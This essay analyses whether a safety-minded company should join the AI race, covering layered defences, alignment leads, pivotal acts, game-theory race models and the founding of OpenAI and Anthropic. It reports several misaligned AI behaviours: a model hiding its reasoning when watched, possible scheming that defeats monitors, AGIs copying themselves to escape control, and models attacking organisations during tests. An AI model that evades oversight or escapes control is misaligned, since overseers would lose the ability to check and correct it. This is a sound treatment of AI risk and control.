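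Layers of defense can be very effective when they miss different attacks. Suppose defenders have three independent layers, and each misses 20% of attacks. Only 0.8% of attacks get through all three. If an uncontrolled system tries one attack in each of five domains, it has about a 4% chance of succeeding in at least one. But if each attack also has a 10% chance of exploiting a weakness that all three layers share, that chance rises to 43%.

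The controlled systems could easily share weaknesses, because many of them might be copies of one model. If an attacker finds an input that fools one copy, it will probably fool the others.

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful good AGIs would fail to defend against bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, the good AGIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. Some bad AGIs may also be impossible to stop once they exist, so the only defence would be to prevent anyone from building them.

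If a controllable system needs its owners' approval to act, they must first decide whether to trust its advice. Suppose it warns them that they must disconnect a national power grid within the hour. They will want to check whether the system is right, whether somebody has tampered with it, and whether they have legal authority to act, while the attacker needs nobody's approval. Owners could let their system act without approval too, but they would then have less chance to correct its mistakes.

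Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert, thinks people would defeat an uncontrollable system anyway. In a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, published as *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he says we could "easily, trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". He expects AI to cause disasters short of extinction, which would give people a chance to stop it. Shapira objects that he can't see anybody at the AI companies with a big red button to press. Korman replies that somebody at another company could raise the alarm, and that if the system's developer could no longer stop it, the American government could attack with drones.

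Korman's reply works best against a system that is still in a few known buildings. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects that there could soon be billions of AI agents, with advantages over people in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. A system that had already copied itself elsewhere would survive the drone strike. But if Korman is right, his reply does little to support the inevitability argument, because the protection would come mainly from existing governments and armies, and the careful company would have less reason to build anything.

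### Sharing alignment research

The careful company could have its system do alignment research and publish the results, so that rivals can make their systems controllable too. This would prevent uncontrollable systems from being built, rather than defend against them afterwards. For it to work, people must be able to trust research done by AI, the methods must suit rivals' differently built systems, and rivals must adopt them.

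Adoption may be the weakest of these steps. Most developers might accept a safety method that makes a model slower or more expensive, but the careful company was worried about the ones that would refuse. Even a developer that adopts the method can't guarantee that an open-weight model will stay safe, because others can download and retrain it to remove its safety training.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the work AI can do. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that AI can assist but "will not be a magic bullet". He thinks solving alignment will take more than one clever idea, and expects many rounds of experiments on making models honest, getting them to follow people's intentions and monitoring large numbers of agents. Meanwhile, companies will keep using imperfectly aligned AI for higher-stakes work, including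 research to make AI more capable.

Dario Amodei calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but warns, in a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that "we may not be able to trust the work of the AI system". If developers have to check every result by hand, they lose much of the benefit of the system's speed.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Alexander's Plan C depends on careful companies using their lead for this kind of research. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Oliver Habryka objects that 6 to 12 months is too short to solve alignment. He also doesn't believe that one side could then "declare the end of history", and he objects to Alexander and his friends betting everything on building "the machine gods" themselves.

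Alexander derived his figure of more than 90% for a really good version of the plan from his overall estimate of the risk from AI, so we can't infer from it how long he thinks the research would take. But his plan, like those of the leading companies, relies on AI taking over most of the alignment work, so AI would have to do a lot of research in a short time.

Six months may be optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months in 2026. If those gaps persist, anyone with enough chips could soon run a model as capable as the careful company's system, and nobody could recall the downloaded copies.

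The figures compare released models, so they may understate the lead of a company that keeps its best model private. Keeping it private would also stop other developers from training their models on its outputs. But a careful company's closest rival is probably another frontier company, which may be less than four months behind.

Suppose a company with a six-month lead over its rival stops just short of building a dangerous system. Making such a system reliably controllable would take five years at the ordinary pace of research, but the company's AI speeds up research tenfold. The rival works only on catching up.

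| Situation | Time until the rival catches up | Alignment research done, measured at the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side's AI speeds up research | 6 months | 6 months |
| Only the careful company has the tenfold speed-up | 6 months | 5 years |
| The rival gains the same speed-up after three months | 3 months and 9 days | 2 years and 9 months |
| The rival steals the company's model after one month and can use it at once | 1 month | 10 months |
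| The rival has the same speed-up from the start | 18 days | 6 months |
| The same, but the company's AI speeds up alignment only fivefold | 18 days | 3 months |

The second row is the only one in which the company finishes its research, and it finishes on the last day, too late to test the result or use it to protect anyone.

If both sides have the same speed-up, it cancels out. The company works ten times faster, but it has a tenth of the time, so it does exactly as much alignment research as it would have done without AI. In general, the amount of research it can do is:

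original gap × (company's speed-up ÷ rival's speed-up)

If the AI is better at making AI more capable than at aligning it, the company is worse off than with no AI help at all (last row). This could easily happen, because researchers can usually measure whether a model has become more capable but may not notice a mistake in alignment until the model is powerful.

A rival might not match the leader's speed-up. If its AI is six months behind, it might have only the fivefold speed-up that the leader had six months earlier. It would then catch up in about 36 days, and in that time the leader could do a year's worth of alignment research. But the rival would catch up sooner if the leader sold access to its latest model. And, as Christiano has warned, a leader that delays for safety gives thieves more time to steal the model.

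Some work, such as training runs and watching how a system behaves in use, doesn't go faster however clever the researchers are. If a fifth of the five years is work of this kind, speeding up the rest tenfold reduces the total only to about 17 months, which is longer than the lead Habryka and Alexander were discussing. Even with an unlimited speed-up, the work would take a year.

These results depend on alignment needing five years of research. If it needs only one year, and all of that work can be sped up tenfold, a company that alone has the speed-up would finish in about five weeks and have most of its six months left. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, so Alexander's confidence and Habryka's disbelief partly reflect different guesses about how much work remains.

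### Showing that control is possible

A government may hesitate to demand something that no developer knows how to do. If one company had a powerful system that it could reliably direct, correct and shut down, regulators could require other companies to show that they could do the same with their systems before using them. Rivals could no longer claim that the requirement amounted to a ban.

The standard would need a test that an uncontrollable system fails. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hid much of its thinking when it had information that somebody was watching, which suggests that such a test could be difficult to design. Governments would also have to apply the standard wherever anyone could build such a system. Passing laws and negotiating treaties usually takes years, while the lead may last months.

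By building a controllable system, the careful company would show that powerful AI works as well as showing that people can control it. There is also a risk that investors or governments could respond by funding more work on making AI powerful than on controlling it.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022) that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to neutral but influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. Evidence of danger might therefore persuade governments before anyone has built the system that the careful company hoped to show could be controlled.

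### Keeping controlled systems ahead

According to Mowshowitz, Barak wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI, so that humans stay in charge and aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. The aligned systems would then keep the misaligned ones from becoming powerful enough to endanger the world. Barak says this won't happen on the current path.

There is some evidence for the monitoring part. Barak wrote in March 2026 that AI had arguably passed the level at which people could reliably supervise it alone, yet alignment was still improving. He said developers could use models to monitor other models because they saw little scheming or collusion between them, and he called this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes a similar approach, in which weaker but aligned models watch stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt,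 chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic versions had worked better than he expected, though researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

The method could stop working suddenly. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* treats oversight as a race in which people need AI's help to keep up. They can rely on that help only while they can catch and fix any tendency of the AI to work against them. If they fall behind, they lose that help and can't recover. Barak also warns that if models become schemers, developers will struggle even to measure their alignment.

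Keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones isn't enough by itself, either. Suppose misaligned systems are always six months behind aligned ones, and any system above a fixed level of capability can endanger the world. If both kinds keep improving, the misaligned systems will cross that level six months after the aligned ones. To prevent this, people have to stop the misaligned systems from improving or strengthen the world's defences fast enough to keep raising the level above what those systems can do.

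In a related criticism, Mowshowitz says that Barak's plan needs a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. In his March post, Barak rejected an AI pause as neither feasible nor practical, and doubted that governments would use the time wisely. A cap might be easier to agree on than a complete halt, but somebody would still have to check what every frontier developer was doing.

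The successes so far come from developers monitoring models they run themselves. To monitor a rival's model, the careful company would need the rival's permission, a law requiring the rival to give it access, or a way to break in.

### Preventing anyone else from building

In AI safety, a "pivotal act" usually means using the first aligned AGI to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. Arbital, a website on alignment theory, defines the term more broadly as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later" (quoted in *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*).

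Yudkowsky's case for such an act starts from the problem Herd describes. He argues that even if one group builds an aligned AGI, another will eventually build one that kills everybody unless the first group uses its AGI to prevent that. He doubts that a weaker system would be enough, because a system weak enough to be safe without solving alignment would be too weak to stop the others. His usual example of such an act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI.

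He explains in a comment on Critch's later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, that he used that example "to be frank about these things being scary". He thinks proposals sound less frightening when they are vague. If somebody suggests that AI drones could enforce a ban, for example, he wants to know who would control the drones and whether the resulting world dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens.

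A commenter on Herd's essay distinguishes between gaining control over the world forever and preventing any other AGI from doing so for the foreseeable future, both of which people call pivotal acts. The commenter suspects the second might be much easier. It would also leave people free to decide later what they wanted.

In *Pivotal Act Intentions*, Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that another project will probably build an unsafe system if the world lets other projects continue. He denies that the first company to build AGI should therefore shut the others down by force. The methods he considers are hacking into competitors' computers and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to break their chips, running mass media campaigns to close them by legal means, and making threats. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported a forcible shutdown.

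His main objection is that the plan does harm long before anybody can carry it out. Employees change jobs and talk, so other companies learn that a competitor intends to destroy their equipment. They come to see the race as one that only the winner survives, so they take more risks to win it. The company planning the act also has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and those people may come to distrust one another. If they ever get the technology, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

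Carrying out the act would also be dangerous because the company would be ordering an AGI to invade other people's property on a vast scale, and the AGI might be deceiving the company. If the company had misjudged the AGI's alignment, this would be an especially dangerous first task to give it.

Critch's alternative is to reach the same outcome through many actions by many institutions, none of which has to seize control. This avoids turning everyone against one company, but it works only if enough governments and companies act in time. Yudkowsky's demand for detail is fair, because a process that depends on hundreds of organisations can fail in more ways than its supporters describe. It is just as fair to ask how a company a few months ahead of its rivals could find and disable all their chips without starting a war.

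Byrnes thinks the only feasible protection may involve extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing the creation of all AGIs, building a massive defence system, or defending the world with friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning they don't accept correction from people. Such AGIs could respond to an attack without waiting for permission. But they would not be controllable, so a company that promised to build a controllable system first would have to break that promise to provide this kind of protection.

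Critch supports developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as devices that destroy electronics with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse. He wants them for cases like an AGI that has leaked onto the internet or a country that is building one recklessly, but he doesn't want AGI companies to plan to build them. If governments could develop such tools without AGI and agree on when to use them, they could enforce a ban before anyone built the first dangerous system, without needing a careful company to build controllable AGI first.

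## Does joining a race make the dangerous outcome more likely?

A careful company that joins the race might build a safer system than its rivals and use it to protect people, but it might also frighten those rivals into hurrying. The fourth premise of the inevitability argument is that joining helps at least as much as it worsens the danger. Researchers can't observe the same race both with and without an extra competitor, so most work on this premise uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

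### Racing and having a reason to race

AI companies say they are racing, and they are plainly moving fast, but Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this doesn't mean speed is good for them. She imagines chess champions who really are playing chess, and playing it aggressively, but whose strategy is badly mistaken because all the prizes at the event are for checkers. She also imagines cities hurrying to drag giant wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so a city can't tell whether it should pull just from seeing its neighbours pull.

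Grace cares about this distinction because people use the race to justify moving fast despite great harm to others. They also use it to justify giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, assuming that rivals' incentives commit them to trying to win. Neither is justified unless the incentives reward racing.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the risk of catastrophe. Two companies each decide whether to wait or race. If both wait, each gets 6. If either races, there may be a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise, a company that races alone gets 10 and the other gets 2, while if both race, each has an even chance of getting 10 or 2, which averages 6. The table gives one company's average payoff at three levels of risk, and the rival faces the same choices.

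| Company | Rival | 20% risk (prisoner's dilemma) | 50% risk (stag hunt) | 100% risk (the winner also dies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Waits | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Waits | Races | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 4.8 | 3 | 0 |

At a 20% risk, racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so two selfish companies should both race. Each then gets 4.8 instead of the 6 they would get if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone doesn't solve it, because a company that is certain its rival will wait still gains by racing. The companies need something that changes the payoffs, such as an agreement with penalties.

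At a 50% risk, the company should race if it expects its rival to race and wait if it expects its rival to wait. This is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. With these payoffs, a selfish company should wait if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is below one in three. Inspections that reassured each side that the other was waiting could end this race without either acting against its own interests.

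If the winner is certain to die along with everyone else, a selfish company should never race. Racing doesn't change the company's fate if its rival is sure to finish, and it gives up a chance of survival if the rival might fail or stop.

The prizes are the same in all three games. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the risk passes 40%, so two people can disagree about whether AI is a race just because they disagree about how dangerous it is.

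The table also assumes that a second racer adds no risk, which is the point in dispute. Suppose a lone racer has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a second racer would raise that to more than about 83%, even a selfish company should stay out while its rival races. A company that valued its rival's payoff as much as its own should not add any risk, because in this example the two payoffs add up to 12 whoever wins. Such a company could justify entering only if it expected its own victory to be better for the world than its rival's.

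### What would make AI a race

Scott Alexander argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) that most important technologies were not races in this sense. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world. Karl Benz and Henry Ford both profited from cars, and so did Toyota much later. Every developed country now has electricity, cars and computers, regardless of which had them first.

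Alexander expected AI to resemble stealth bombers more than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were unusual because a country either had them or didn't. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were somewhat easier to detect. He thought a country two years behind in AI would similarly have slightly worse AI rather than none.

He accepted that AI would be a race if, past some threshold, it could improve itself so quickly that a country with a six-month lead gained fusion power and starships overnight. But he thought an AI that changed that fast would almost certainly escape control, because its developers would have no time to find and fix its faults. Winning would therefore probably be fatal in the one case where a lead of a few months would be decisive. He accused some people of inconsistency for treating AI as an ordinary technology when discussing safety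 but as a decisive one when discussing China.

This leaves out cases in between. A country with a six-month lead in hacking or missile defence might gain a serious military advantage without a sudden leap in AI capability. Companies also compete for customers, who may not come back to a product that arrives late. These are real rewards for speed, but a company racing for customers can hardly claim that it must do so for humanity to survive.

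Alexander's fallback was for the good guys to win a race, which assumed that they knew how to align AI. He called this academic at the time because nobody knew how.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

The best-known model of an AI race comes from the technical report *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

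The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams don't mind who succeeds when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

With two teams that know each other's capabilities, a few lines of algebra give the result. Let the leader be ahead by Δ and choose safety *s*. The follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. If it does, it wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − e. So the follower has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e). The two are equal when:

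s = Δ ÷ e

The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the follower's enmity, capped at 1, because a less safe rival would overtake it if it chose more safety, and it would run a needless risk if it chose less. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but that would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win, which is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If enmity fell to 0.2, the leader could choose complete safety. If enmity rose to 1, the chance of disaster would be 80%. In every case the team that started ahead wins, so the competition only makes the winner less safe.

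Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Since a team can gain at most 1 by abandoning safety, a high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
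|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' have little reason to cut corners on safety, because they can't tell whether doing so would change who wins. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

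The order of the last two rows can change. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is only 0.4, two teams that know everything have a 73% chance of disaster, compared with 82% for two that know only their own capability. So low enmity can make openness between rivals safer than secrecy, at least when cutting corners gives a big advantage. But in this model, teams that know nothing are always at least as safe.

Adding teams raises the risk in every case in the table, but it can lower the risk slightly in other cases, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

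### What a careful newcomer does to the leader

The same formula can illustrate what happens when a careful company enters the race. This goes beyond the original model, in which every team has the same enmity and no new teams can join. Suppose company A leads company B by 0.4, and each has an enmity of 0.5 towards the others. Then A's safety is 0.8. Now suppose company C enters, and everyone can see how capable it is. Each follower puts an upper limit on the leader's safety, so the leader's safety depends on the lowest of these limits.

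| Company C's position and enmity | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | A | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 behind A, enmity 0.5 | A | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 behind A, enmity 0.1 | A | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 ahead of A | C | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.45 ahead of A | C | 0.9 | 10% |

If C enters just behind the leader, A, it quadruples the risk if its enmity is ordinary, but does not increase it if its enmity is 0.125 or less. Entering just ahead of A is equally dangerous, because C must then cut safety to stay in front. C makes the world safer only if its lead over A is longer than A's lead over B was before C entered.

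A newcomer that starts behind can win only by being less safe than the leader. With A's safety at 0.8, C would have to reduce its own below 0.7 to overtake A from 0.1 behind. This is a serious problem for a company that justifies joining the race by saying its system would be safer. The company could avoid it if it knew how to make AI safe while losing less speed than its rivals do, but the model doesn't allow for that. Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast that safety would take less than a tenth as much work as the rest of the AI would have made such an advantage plausible, but nothing since then suggests that safety takes so little work.

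Enmity measures only how much a company would mind if a rival succeeded, not how much it fears that the rival will lose control of its AI. A company that worries solely about uncontrollable AI should have almost no enmity, because it would be glad to see anyone else build a controllable system. Alexander's 2023 essay gives another reason for low enmity. He thought an aligned superintelligence would create so much wealth that it would hardly matter whether Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Mark Zuckerberg controlled it, as long as the winner wasn't a sadist. Many people would mind living under a permanent dictatorship much more than that. A company may also want the money and prestige of winning, and that desire counts as enmity in the model even if its founders never think of it that way.

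C could also promise never to cut corners, whatever its rivals did. If A believed this, it could ignore C, and the risk would stay at 20%. But C would then lose the race, and A would have to be sure that C would keep its promise after falling behind.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. The researchers could reproduce these patterns with a small set of simple strategies, and concluded that both competition and people's appetite for risk matter. Nobody could die in the game, so the result is weak evidence of how a company would treat a danger to its own staff. But it suggests that a company's intentions when it joins a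 race are a poor guide to how it will behave once it is losing.

### Later models

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds to a race between two states. The state with the higher score is still more likely to win, but how much more likely depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A score that is 0.2 higher gives a 73% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5, and 98% when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, with the same safety levels.

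Races are usually safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances only slightly, and few states will think that worth the risk. Luck also changes the finding about information. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and sacrifice safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is larger only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. In one of their simulations, openness became riskier than secrecy when decisiveness passed about 6.

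Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race. Steady trends in capability suggest that more chips and money produce progress fairly reliably, which would make decisiveness high, but the top companies are so close that a lucky idea could change which one leads. Competitors' beliefs about decisiveness matter more than its true level. If they wrongly think that a little extra speed guarantees victory, they will cut corners on safety for no benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid progress could have this effect.

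They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser can cause one too by testing its technology, each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and spends less on safety. This fits AI better than the original assumption. Companies run powerful systems internally before anyone has won the race, and in the hacking incidents of summer 2026, models attacked real organisations during tests. A careful newcomer therefore adds one more place where an accident can happen, even if it never catches up.

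In another model, a close race is sometimes safer than an uneven one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state waits unless it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous, as in the earlier model. But a very hostile state that is behind and fairly capable will gamble on deploying early. If it catches up, it can compete without taking such a big risk, so the danger falls.

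For a careful company, a narrow gap isn't always the problem. Entering behind a hostile rival may be safer than entering ahead of one, because taking the lead leaves the rival behind and desperate. If the company enters with little enmity and then falls behind, that may also be fairly harmless, because it would rather wait than gamble.

Stafford and his co-authors found that safety research can also be dangerous, because making a technology safer can encourage states to use it when they would otherwise have held back. Suppose two states each refuse to deploy a weapon that has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Researchers halve that to 15%, and both states decide to deploy it. If the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster rises from zero to about 28%. The effect matters most where states are still holding back. Once everyone is deploying the most dangerous version,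 making it safer reduces the risk.

None of these models settles whether a careful company should join, partly because they were built to answer other questions. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume both states are in the race, and suggest that a better model would let them stay out. In *Racing to the Precipice*, an extra competitor can make others careless, but it can't attract investors, train engineers who later move to rivals or make the dangerous system arrive sooner. Leaving out these effects makes joining look less dangerous.

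These models also leave out ways a careful company could reduce the danger, such as teaching other companies better safety methods, helping governments write laws and warning the public. A careful company might do enough of this to outweigh the damage from making its rivals hurry. To find out whether any has, we need to look at [what such companies did after they joined], not at game theory.

Rivals may also be able to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each state would lose by breaking it. But when the rewards of being first are high, such a pact works only if the gap between the rivals is of certain sizes.

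### How rival states might react

Governments, unlike companies, can attack whoever is ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominating the world through AI. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could start by hacking the rival's training runs and, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Since each side would expect this, neither would openly try to dominate.

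If this is right, a careful developer has a problem that the models above leave out. The developer needs a long lead to have time to make its AI safe and to protect anyone, but a long lead would provoke an attack. A rival state would have little reason to believe that the developer wanted the lead only to make AI safe.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons why the sabotage might never happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. Cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and bombing a rival's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous because the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself,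 much as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. A race would also increase what is at stake in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

War is one of the three dangers they identify. Another is losing the race, since at most one side can win. The third is that everyone loses control of AI, because racing leaves less time for alignment, diverts money from it and makes it harder for the two countries to work together. They quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials who can't bear to fall behind might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". Those officials have an enmity close to 1, in the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*.

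The earlier model of a careful developer, in which finishing first and blocking the rival cut the total risk from 45% to 25%, leaves out the danger of war. A race would cancel that benefit if it created a 27% chance of an equally catastrophic war. If the developer has only a 40% chance of finishing first, so that joining cuts the risk to 37%, a 13% chance of war is enough. These figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that the threat of war defeats the argument for joining mainly when joining would otherwise reduce the risk only a little.

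Some people think a national lead would make AI safer. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States compete hard to stay ahead, so it could later use part of its lead to work on alignment and negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not attack first, and that it would then accept American rules or could be disarmed without unacceptable harm. The plan also assumes that Washington would use the lead for safety, in which they say the Trump administration has shown little interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further, arguing that perfect security is impossible and that the safety buffer people cite to justify building superintelligence fast would not exist.

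It isn't clear that China is trying to win a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote a researcher who attributes the story of a Chinese sprint almost entirely to people connected with the United States. Washington has also allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. This evidence comes from public behaviour, though, and China could be hiding a programme, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons work. But if China isn't racing, an American sprint could persuade it to start. Mistaken fear of a rival can drive a real build-up, as it did during the missile gap scare.

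Even rival states don't want one another to lose control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries could similarly share alignment methods, and that if one state found a good method, others would probably adopt it. The model by Stafford and colleagues gives some reason for caution, because a method that made AI only a little safer might encourage a hesitant government to deploy it.

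### The case for going faster now

The best argument that speed reduces the danger concerns unused hardware. If developers stop improving AI while chip makers carry on, far more computing power will build up than existing models need, a stockpile known as a hardware overhang. Whoever resumes development can use all of it at once, and AI may advance suddenly before anyone has studied the stages in between. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a version of this argument in 2023.

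A pause in AI development could lead to a large leap when training resumes. The compute used in the biggest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If developers paused for three years and the available hardware kept growing at that rate, the next run could be 125 times the size of the last. If better algorithms also cut the compute requirement threefold each year, the effect would be like a run about 3,400 times larger. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same point in smaller steps and could have found and fixed problems at each one. A sudden leap would also create the conditions in which Alexander thought AI would become an almost hopeless race.

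However, how fast hardware accumulates depends on what AI developers do. Their demand is the main reason anyone is building such enormous data centres, and many of those projects would lose their funding if nobody could train bigger models. If hardware grew by only 50% a year during the pause, the next run would be about 3.4 times the size of the last, which is less than an ordinary year's growth. Chip makers have other customers, and governments might keep buying for military use, so the true figure could be anywhere between this and what it would be if hardware kept growing at its usual rate.

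Governments that could enforce a pause could also end it gradually, letting training runs grow in steps with tests after each one. The overhang is much more dangerous if the pause collapses, because a cheat or the first country to leave could use everything that had built up. That is a good reason to limit chips as well as training runs, as some proposals do.

Moving fast doesn't necessarily use up the overhang either. A company could avoid a later leap by making full use of existing chips, but the leading companies are paying for many more. Each new data centre also lets more copies of a finished system run, so a race that adds many more chips could make a dangerous AI arrive more suddenly.

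Gradual progress still has value because researchers learn things from a powerful model that they can't learn from a weak one. A year spent studying systems close to the dangerous level may be worth several years of waiting. But going faster now gives researchers more time with those systems only if it makes the last steps slower, and competitors who have raced to that point are unlikely to slow down without an agreement.

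The overhang argument applies mainly to a pause in which everyone stops. If only one careful company stays out, its rivals keep training ever larger models and may buy the chips it would have used, so little overhang builds up. The argument is therefore a reason to be wary of a badly designed global pause, but it gives a single company little reason to join the race.

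## What happened when safety-minded companies joined the frontier?

OpenAI and Anthropic entered the race because their founders thought people who worried about the danger of AI should help build it. Their history since then is the closest thing to a test of premise 4, that joining the race doesn't add more danger than it removes.

### What the founders said

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

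Altman went almost straight from premise 1 to the conclusion. He did suggest that the technology should belong to the world through a non-profit and that the project would support regulation. Those are reasons to prefer OpenAI to Google as the owner of powerful AI, but they don't explain why OpenAI would be better at controlling it or how Google would respond to a rival.

OpenAI took up the second problem in its charter of April 2018. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. People now call this promise the "stop and assist" clause. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. It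 also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI itself, because campaigning for safety and good policy would not be enough.

A company that kept this promise would have almost no enmity towards a careful rival, the condition that lets the leader in *Racing to the Precipice* choose complete safety. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it has never announced that one is. Anthropic is the obvious candidate. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AGI. If they were right, a rival only months behind them was well inside the two-year window. OpenAI could reply that the clause covers only a rival that would reach AGI first, but it could say that for as long as it expected to win.

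Anthropic began in 2021. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that all seven founders came from OpenAI and said they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start. Anthropic has since described its position as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier than with developers who care less about safety. Vox reports that Anthropic also thinks it can't do the most important safety research without building advanced models. That second reason could hold even if powerful AI weren't inevitable, provided that the value of the research outweighs the harm from speeding up AI development.

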